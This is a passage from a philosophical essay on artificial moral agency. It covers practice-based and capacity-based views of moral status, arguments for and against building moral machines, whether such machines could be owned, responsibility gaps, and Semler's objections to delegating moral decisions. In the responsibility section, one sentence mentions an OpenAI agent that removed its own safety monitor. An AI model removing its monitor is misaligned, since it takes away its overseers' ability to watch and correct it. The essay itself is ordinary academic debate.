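Stenseke develops a view of this kind, which he calls a practice-first approach. On this view, a moral agent is someone who responds to the expectations, obligations and rules of a particular social setting. We begin with a practice, such as friendship, and work out which capacities a participant needs. He recognises that practices and capacities can conflict. People may treat an AI companion as a moral agent even if it lacks the capacities, and slave-owning societies refused to recognise people who clearly had them.

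His solution is that capacities and practices create each other over the history of a species and a culture, in each person's development, and in everyday dealings. For example, a mother asks her three-year-old why he hit his sister, long before he can give a proper answer. Because she keeps asking, he gradually learns to think about his reasons. Stenseke's *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency* similarly holds that moral relationships include the facts that make someone a moral agent but also go beyond them.

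This view largely escapes Semler's objections, but only by giving capacities an important role again. A doll would never learn to answer, however patiently the mother questioned it. We can call the slave-owners' practice mistaken because the people they enslaved had the relevant capacities. So practices help to explain how someone becomes a moral agent, but it doesn't follow that being one consists in being treated as one. Stenseke would probably resist this distinction, since he regards capacities and practices as two aspects of one whole. He has a point, because communities differ in what they count as a binding promise or a proper apology, and we can't specify the capacity to make either without looking at some practice.

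Stenseke thinks that interactions between people and machines aren't yet stable and regular enough to produce general norms the way human relationships do. He also suggests that machines might make new kinds of relationships possible, which we shouldn't judge by human standards.

In his reading of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, Klara, is an artificial companion, Stenseke argues that her moral standing ultimately depends on how others see her, whatever she is like from within. But the other characters judge her by her behaviour and by their beliefs about consciousness and personhood, including the belief that there is something special inside each of us. When they grant or refuse her standing, they are trying to give the correct answer, so relationism doesn't simply describe our practice.

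Torrance agrees with relationists that people will probably treat many robots as conscious, but he insists that society could be wrong. People might protect robots that feel nothing, or ignore robots that suffer. His realism therefore avoids Semler's objections. But he connects moral status to the capacity for conscious satisfaction and suffering, which matters more obviously for moral patients than for moral agents. If Semler is right that agents need no feelings, realism may even be easier to defend for agents than for patients. The neighbours can find out over a summer whether the gardener changes its plans when they give it a good reason, but they may never find out whether it feels pain.

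### White's two sources of status

White accepts both sides of this dispute because he thinks moral status comes partly from the agent's own human-like architecture and autonomy, which he wants designers to aim for, and partly from recognition by others. They must accept the agent as a moral agent before it can join the moral community. White takes the idea of recognition from Coeckelbergh but says that it is "not enough on its own", because people may personify machines too much.

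White expects the two sources of moral agency to agree in the best case. If an agent had the right inner qualities and behaved so well that others imitated it, he says, it would qualify "without contest". But the two can conflict, as when pet rock owners gave recognition to something with no inner life. In that case, White sides with the inner criteria.

White discusses David Levy's argument that people will feel affection for conscious robots and so come to regard them as having rights. Levy also worries that people who mistreat human-like robots may go on to mistreat other people. White adds that a robot we rely on every day becomes part of our extended self, and so deserves similar respect. These may be good reasons to treat a robot well, but they don't show that it is a moral agent. The last two would apply just as much to a robot with no conscience.

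The opposite conflict would arise if a robot had a working ACTWith conscience but everyone treated it as an appliance. If recognition were part of moral agency, the robot would become a moral agent when its neighbours changed their minds, even though the robot itself had not changed. White can avoid this result by saying that the robot is a moral agent because of its architecture, and that recognition makes it a member of the community. A shipwrecked sailor is likewise a moral agent before the islanders agree to deal with him.

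Recognition would still affect what such a robot became, because an ACTWith agent learns from the people it meets. If nobody reasoned with the robot, thanked it or reproached it, it would have little chance to learn what moral life involves. People who waited for proof of moral agency before treating it as a possible moral agent might prevent it from becoming one. But if they gave it full standing on a first impression, they might be responding only to its face. We deal with a similar problem by letting learner drivers practise with an instructor beside them. The neighbours could likewise hold the robot gardener to small promises, and give up if it still didn't understand promises after several summers.

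## Should moral agents be manufactured at all?

The makers of a robot gardener had to decide whether to build a moral agent at all before its neighbours had to decide how to treat it.

Eric Dietrich gives the most radical reason for manufacturing moral agents. He thinks evolution made humans immoral, and he proposes that we build "Homo sapiens 2.0", robots with only what is good in humanity, and then leave the planet to them. White finds this less shocking than it sounds, since parents and teachers also hope to produce people better than themselves. But parents don't intend their children to replace everyone else. And if cruelty and racism are bad because of what they do to people, it makes little sense to address them by eliminating people.

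White would rather we improved ourselves by trying to teach machines. The computer scientist James Gips had a similar hope in 1994. He thought programming ethical theories would expose their hidden assumptions, and that we might learn to behave better. This has already happened on a small scale, since anyone who tries to program Asimov's first law soon finds that it can forbid every available action. But we can learn this from the attempt even if it fails, and without selling the robot.

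Versenyi's argument for a duty to build moral robots rests on Kant's idea that a rational being wills the development of all its powers, because they serve all sorts of possible ends. White agrees and says that not building them would be immoral. But Kant's duty to develop our talents leaves us a good deal of choice about which ones. Someone who could become either a surgeon or a violinist doesn't do wrong by giving up the violin. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, even argue that we may prevent robots from achieving moral personality, as long as our intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

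The most common reason for manufacturing moral agents is practical. Robots can hurt people, and Matthias Scheutz says the only way to minimise the harm is to build robots that can recognise and resolve moral problems as people do. White worries about robot nurses in particular. A human nurse may fight an insurer that wants to stop paying for a dying patient's care, but a robot without a conscience would just apply the insurer's calculation.

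### Do the usual reasons stand up?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that none of the reasons machine ethicists usually give is good enough. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan answer these arguments point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

Both sides are arguing about a much simpler agent than the one White wants. One of Formosa and Ryan's examples is a driverless car that can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They consider it an artificial moral agent, although it has no mind and nobody could blame it. In Moor's terms, it is an explicit ethical agent.

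Some machine ethicists say moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such places without making moral decisions. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program they describe, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises a human operator, who decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan agree about Corti, and also that a machine doesn't need ethics just because it can hurt someone, as a toaster can. But a car that must brake within a fraction of a second has no time to consult a human.

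Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think we should prevent harm from robots the way we do with lawnmowers, which we make safe by putting a guard over the blades. They would call the resulting robot "safe" rather than "moral", because "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety isn't enough. A robot that would never push anyone into a river might still let someone drown. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to choose between patients. And a patient may refuse a drug that would be good for her, so that her safety conflicts with her autonomy.

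These are moral choices, but it is less clear that the machine has to make them. A hospital can write a triage policy in advance, and a robot can apply it. The car that counts pedestrians also applies a choice its designers made. If they had written the same rule to reduce insurance claims, the car would steer the same way.

The case for moral machines is stronger when situations are too complex for anyone to write the policy in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such machines operate. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its next move, but this didn't matter because it could only play Go. Robbins later compared this to a dishwasher, which encloses its moving parts so they can't hit anyone. Self-driving cars would similarly be confined to roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave people everywhere else with human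 drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car on a restricted road could still break down in front of another.

A software agent that people use for many kinds of work is even harder to confine. In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI argues for good judgment with a version of the complexity argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that companies should sell narrower products, but those would lack much of what makes these agents useful.

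Some people expect the public to trust robots more if the robots have ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that it is odd to recommend moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because we would trust them. Formosa and Ryan partly agree. They note that a bomb that might refuse to explode near a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb, although we may trust it more in another sense if we understand its reasons. They conclude that trust doesn't settle whether we should build moral machines.

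**Preventing misuse.** A moral machine might refuse to help someone do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking, and a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple alcohol lock does worse, because it can't consider her situation. They are right that the simple lock also involves a moral choice. However, a car that makes exceptions for good reasons will also start for a driver who lies convincingly, unless it can check the driver's story.

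One argument for building artificial moral agents is that they could behave more morally than people. Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but a robot could, and Arkin expects that military robots wouldn't rape or pillage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this argument assumes there are moral truths we can know and use to judge the machine. They add that moral judgment may require emotion, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan say their argument needs no theory of moral truth. A driver who must suddenly hit either a tree or a child can only act on instinct, while a self-driving car has time to take the relevant factors into account. But this is an improvement only if the car takes the right factors into account. Otherwise, every car of that model will make the same mistake.

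**Understanding morality.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt Gips's hope, because people don't reason by applying ethical theories. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson. The Andersons say it extracted a previously unstated principle of medical ethics from experts' judgments. But even if Gips was right, his reason supports research, which the moratorium would allow.

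In another response to the critique, Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) describe the goal of machine ethics as building either explicitly ethical machines or implicitly ethical ones, which avoid unethical consequences by design. By this definition, the safe robot that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend might already count as an artificial moral agent, so part of the dispute is about terminology. Formosa and Ryan show that some machines should take account of more than safety. But their argument doesn't require a machine that is responsible for what it does, so it can't justify building one.

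### Would Kant forbid a Kantian machine?

In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that if we built a machine that followed Kant's ethics, we would violate Kant's ethics by building it. The argument, which White discusses at length in *Autonomous Reboot*, goes roughly like this:

1. We must never treat a moral agent merely as a means, but always also as an end.
2. People's reasons for building moral machines are all about human purposes.
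3. So in building a Kantian machine, we would treat it merely as a means.
4. We would also be hypocrites, because we would be asking it to follow rules that don't permit its creation.
5. The machine would work this out and conclude that its own existence is morally abhorrent.

Tonkens adds that the machine would have to be free to act wrongly and would have a claim to rights like ours. He assumes that machine ethicists want neither.

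White accepts that a Kantian machine must be free to do wrong, but considers it permissible to build one. If its makers act in good conscience and leave it free to pursue its own moral duty, they treat it as an end. White also follows Versenyi in holding that the moral law tells us to promote moral ends rather than specifically human ones, so it doesn't matter whether a moral agent has a human body. For White, dignity comes from governing oneself for the sake of a community of moral agents. A machine that did this would have earned its rights, and requiring a natural birth as well would be prejudice.

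The third step can be answered without White's disputed reading of Kant, because Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. A farmer may want a child partly because he will need help with the cows, and can still love her, educate her and let her leave to become a dentist. The fourth step depends on the third, so it fails too. The fifth would fail even if the makers had done wrong. If a couple had a baby in order to sell it, the child would have good reason to condemn them when she grew up, but no reason to find her own existence abhorrent.

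White's answer requires the makers to leave the machine free, but some of his suggestions fit badly with that. He imagines a robot with a light that turns from blue to red as the actions it considers depart from its ideal, and a number on its chest that scores its past conduct. In time we might permit the robot to cover the display. Few people would think we respected a human being's dignity if we made her wear such a display. White also calls these machines "perfectly reliable", because an agent in harmony with Kant's kingdom of ends would be reluctant to leave it. But a reluctant agent can still do wrong, so the machine would be reliable only in the way a very good person is.

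*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics* starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because a genuine moral agent must be able to act immorally, we can't morally want robots to be moral agents and should want them only to simulate moral behaviour. This argument seems to count against having children too, but the scale is different, because a company could sell a million copies of a robot before anyone discovered a flaw in its character.

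### Who could own a moral agent?

White begins the 2013 chapter with a passage in which Aristotle says that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. White gives freedom from drudgery as one reason to build moral machines, but later says that they can't be "disposable tools" and that we shouldn't build them as slaves, as weapons or for our pleasure. To explain why, White asks how we would feel if robots manipulated our dating habits to breed a docile human race with no goals of its own.

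This undermines much of the practical argument. Suppose a care home needs someone to watch its patients at night, and a robot costs as much as two years of a nurse's wages. The home would save a lot of money if it could own the robot and use it every night for ten years. But if the robot is a full moral agent and nobody may own it, the manufacturer can't sell it. The home would have to offer it a job, and the robot could ask for pay, refuse some tasks or resign. The robot might still be an excellent colleague, but the home could also find an excellent colleague by hiring a nurse.

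If a designer tried to solve the problem by making the robot love night shifts, the worry about manipulation would return, because the designer would have instilled that value for the customer's benefit.

Formosa and Ryan argue that whether machine servitude is wrong depends on the machine. We can use robot vacuum cleaners and the car that counts pedestrians as we like, because they have no important moral status. Using a general-purpose moral machine without consciousness as a slave might be indirectly wrong, since cruelty to a humanlike robot could encourage cruelty to people. A machine with consciousness and free will would have rights like ours. Formosa and Ryan say this is a reason to treat it well, not against making it, just as the wrongness of enslaving babies is no reason not to have them. That seems right, but they also suggest that it might be better for such machines to exist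 in a world that enslaves them than not to exist, which a slaveholder could also have said about the children born on his estate.

Joanna Bryson's solution is to keep robots in our service and deliberately design them not to be moral agents. Semler's view allows another solution, because she assumes that a moral agent without consciousness would not be a moral patient. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect a human from even a minor violation of rights, because it would have no interests to weigh against ours. The care home could own such a machine without wronging it.

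White can't easily accept this solution, because *Autonomous Reboot* bases dignity on moral self-government, regardless of what it feels like. The success of the practical argument therefore depends on whether moral status comes from feeling or from moral agency itself. If it comes from feeling, an unfeeling moral agent could be a very useful worker, but if it comes from moral agency, engineers who succeeded would have made something no one could rightly own. A buyer who didn't know which view was right would therefore risk owning a slave.

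### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a robot nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient dies. There is a responsibility gap if someone ought to answer for the death but nobody properly can. Whether calling the robot a moral agent closes the gap depends on what the robot is.

If the robot isn't a moral agent, calling it one makes things worse, because people may blame the robot instead of the hospital or the manufacturer. We already face this danger if Semler was right in 2025 that existing AI systems are not moral agents. For example, anyone who blames the OpenAI agent that removed its safety monitor may forget to ask who gave it the power to do so.

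There may still be cases where everyone involved took reasonable care. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can deal with these, and cite Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance for users of driverless cars. If a million cars did £40 million of damage in a year, each user would pay £40, and victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault. Some victims would also want someone punished, and John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable person to punish the "retribution gap". Insurance can't close that gap, but perhaps it should stay open if nobody deserves punishment.

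If the robot were only a deontic moral agent in Semler's sense, it might have wronged the patient without anyone being to blame for that particular wrong. If an ordinary machine had done the same thing, we would call it a malfunction. The robot's moral agency would therefore have created a gap in responsibility that wasn't there before.

We could blame a fully responsible robot for the harm it caused. That wouldn't excuse a hospital that had put it on a ward without proper checks, since an employer and an employee can both be at fault. A harmed patient's family may also want compensation. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog owner, who may have to answer for what the dog does. If White is right that nobody may own a moral agent, that comparison no longer applies, and the robot would need wages or insurance to compensate the family as a human professional would.

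### Turning actions into behaviour

Semler thinks something can go wrong even when a machine does no harm and makes every decision correctly. In her main example, Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees, and there is a right choice. She could toss a coin, which would be wrong because a coin is no guide to the right choice. She could ask her assistant manager, who has good judgment. Or she could use an AI system that has all the relevant files, chooses as reliably as the assistant manager and gives equally good reasons. Semler argues that using the AI system would be wrong because the choice should be a moral action, and the system would turn it into mere behaviour.

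Her argument begins with the person who is harmed. If a passer-by pushes Marcel over and breaks his arm, Marcel can demand an apology and compensation, but he has no complaint against the wind if it does the same. Suppose Fabiana loses her job and thinks the decision was mistaken. She can say that the assistant manager wronged her if he made the decision, but she can't make that complaint against the AI system, even though the harm would be the same.

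Semler argues that Fabiana isn't better off just because nobody has wronged her, since her right to a fair decision is trivial if nothing that makes the decision could respect or violate it. Semler compares this to promises. We could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but people would then lose the good of having promises they can hold us to.

A better objection is that Camilla wronged Fabiana by using the system. Semler replies that Fabiana's complaint is about losing her job, not about the procedure. But Semler also says that Camilla can "delegate" the decision by committing herself to follow the system's result. If so, Camilla still dismisses Fabiana, and Fabiana can complain to her about the dismissal itself. Likewise, if a judge convicts an innocent man because of a faulty fingerprint machine, it is still the judge who convicts him. Semler's argument works better when the system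 both makes the decision and carries it out, as an autonomous weapon does.

Semler's argument doesn't depend on her claim that current AI systems have no beliefs or desires, a claim that now looks doubtful. She says that if these systems can act but are not moral agents, we would be replacing moral actions with mere actions, and much the same objection would apply.

Semler also argues that if we left all our moral decisions to reliable machines, we would hardly ever perform a moral action except when setting the machines up. She thinks this would be a loss even if the results were good, because moral action is valuable in itself. We might also lose our moral skills through lack of practice and become more isolated from each other. Formosa and Ryan reply that we could still practise these skills in our relationships and through literature and video games. This is plausible if we delegate a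 few kinds of decision, but less so if managers, doctors and judges all delegate the hard ones.

Semler accepts some delegation. A calendar program may decide whose meeting comes first, because little is at stake. Someone in Fabiana's position might prefer the machine's decision and give up her claim to a human one. Danaher suggests that a tragic choice, in which every option is partly wrong, may sometimes be better left to a machine. Semler would prohibit autonomous weapons from making moral decisions because so much is at stake for their victims.

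### Moral agents in the wrong job

If a machine were a genuine moral agent, delegating to it wouldn't replace moral action with mere behaviour. Semler still thinks it shouldn't have certain jobs if it lacked consciousness. Preferring a human moral agent to an artificial one may seem like prejudice, since we should be indifferent between two equally competent human doctors.

Semler thinks that whether we should manufacture moral agents depends on whether moral agency is all that matters in the job they would do. In one example, Mel's car has broken down, she needs to get home to her sick cat, and a mechanic has to decide whether it would be fair to let her jump the queue. Mel needs someone who will listen to her reasons and weigh them against the other customers' claims, which an unfeeling moral agent could do. In another, a commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a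 mission that may kill her. An artificial commander could weigh the risk just as well as a human, but Semler thinks it would lack something the role requires.

Semler argues that a machine that had no feelings and was not a moral patient couldn't have a genuine relationship with Eleanor or take part in the emotional side of responsibility. If the mission failed, it could admit a mistake and change its methods, but it couldn't feel remorse. She says we should prefer a human for roles that require such relationships or feelings.

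The example is persuasive, but it isn't obvious that feelings explain why. Human generals send soldiers they have never met to their deaths, and a general who felt nothing about it might still be fit to command. Eleanor may care more that her commander could also die, and so understands what she is being ordered to risk. Either explanation would rule out the unfeeling machine. The army could meet the objection by having the machine advise a human commander, but if the commander always followed its advice, Eleanor could reasonably doubt that the human was really in command.
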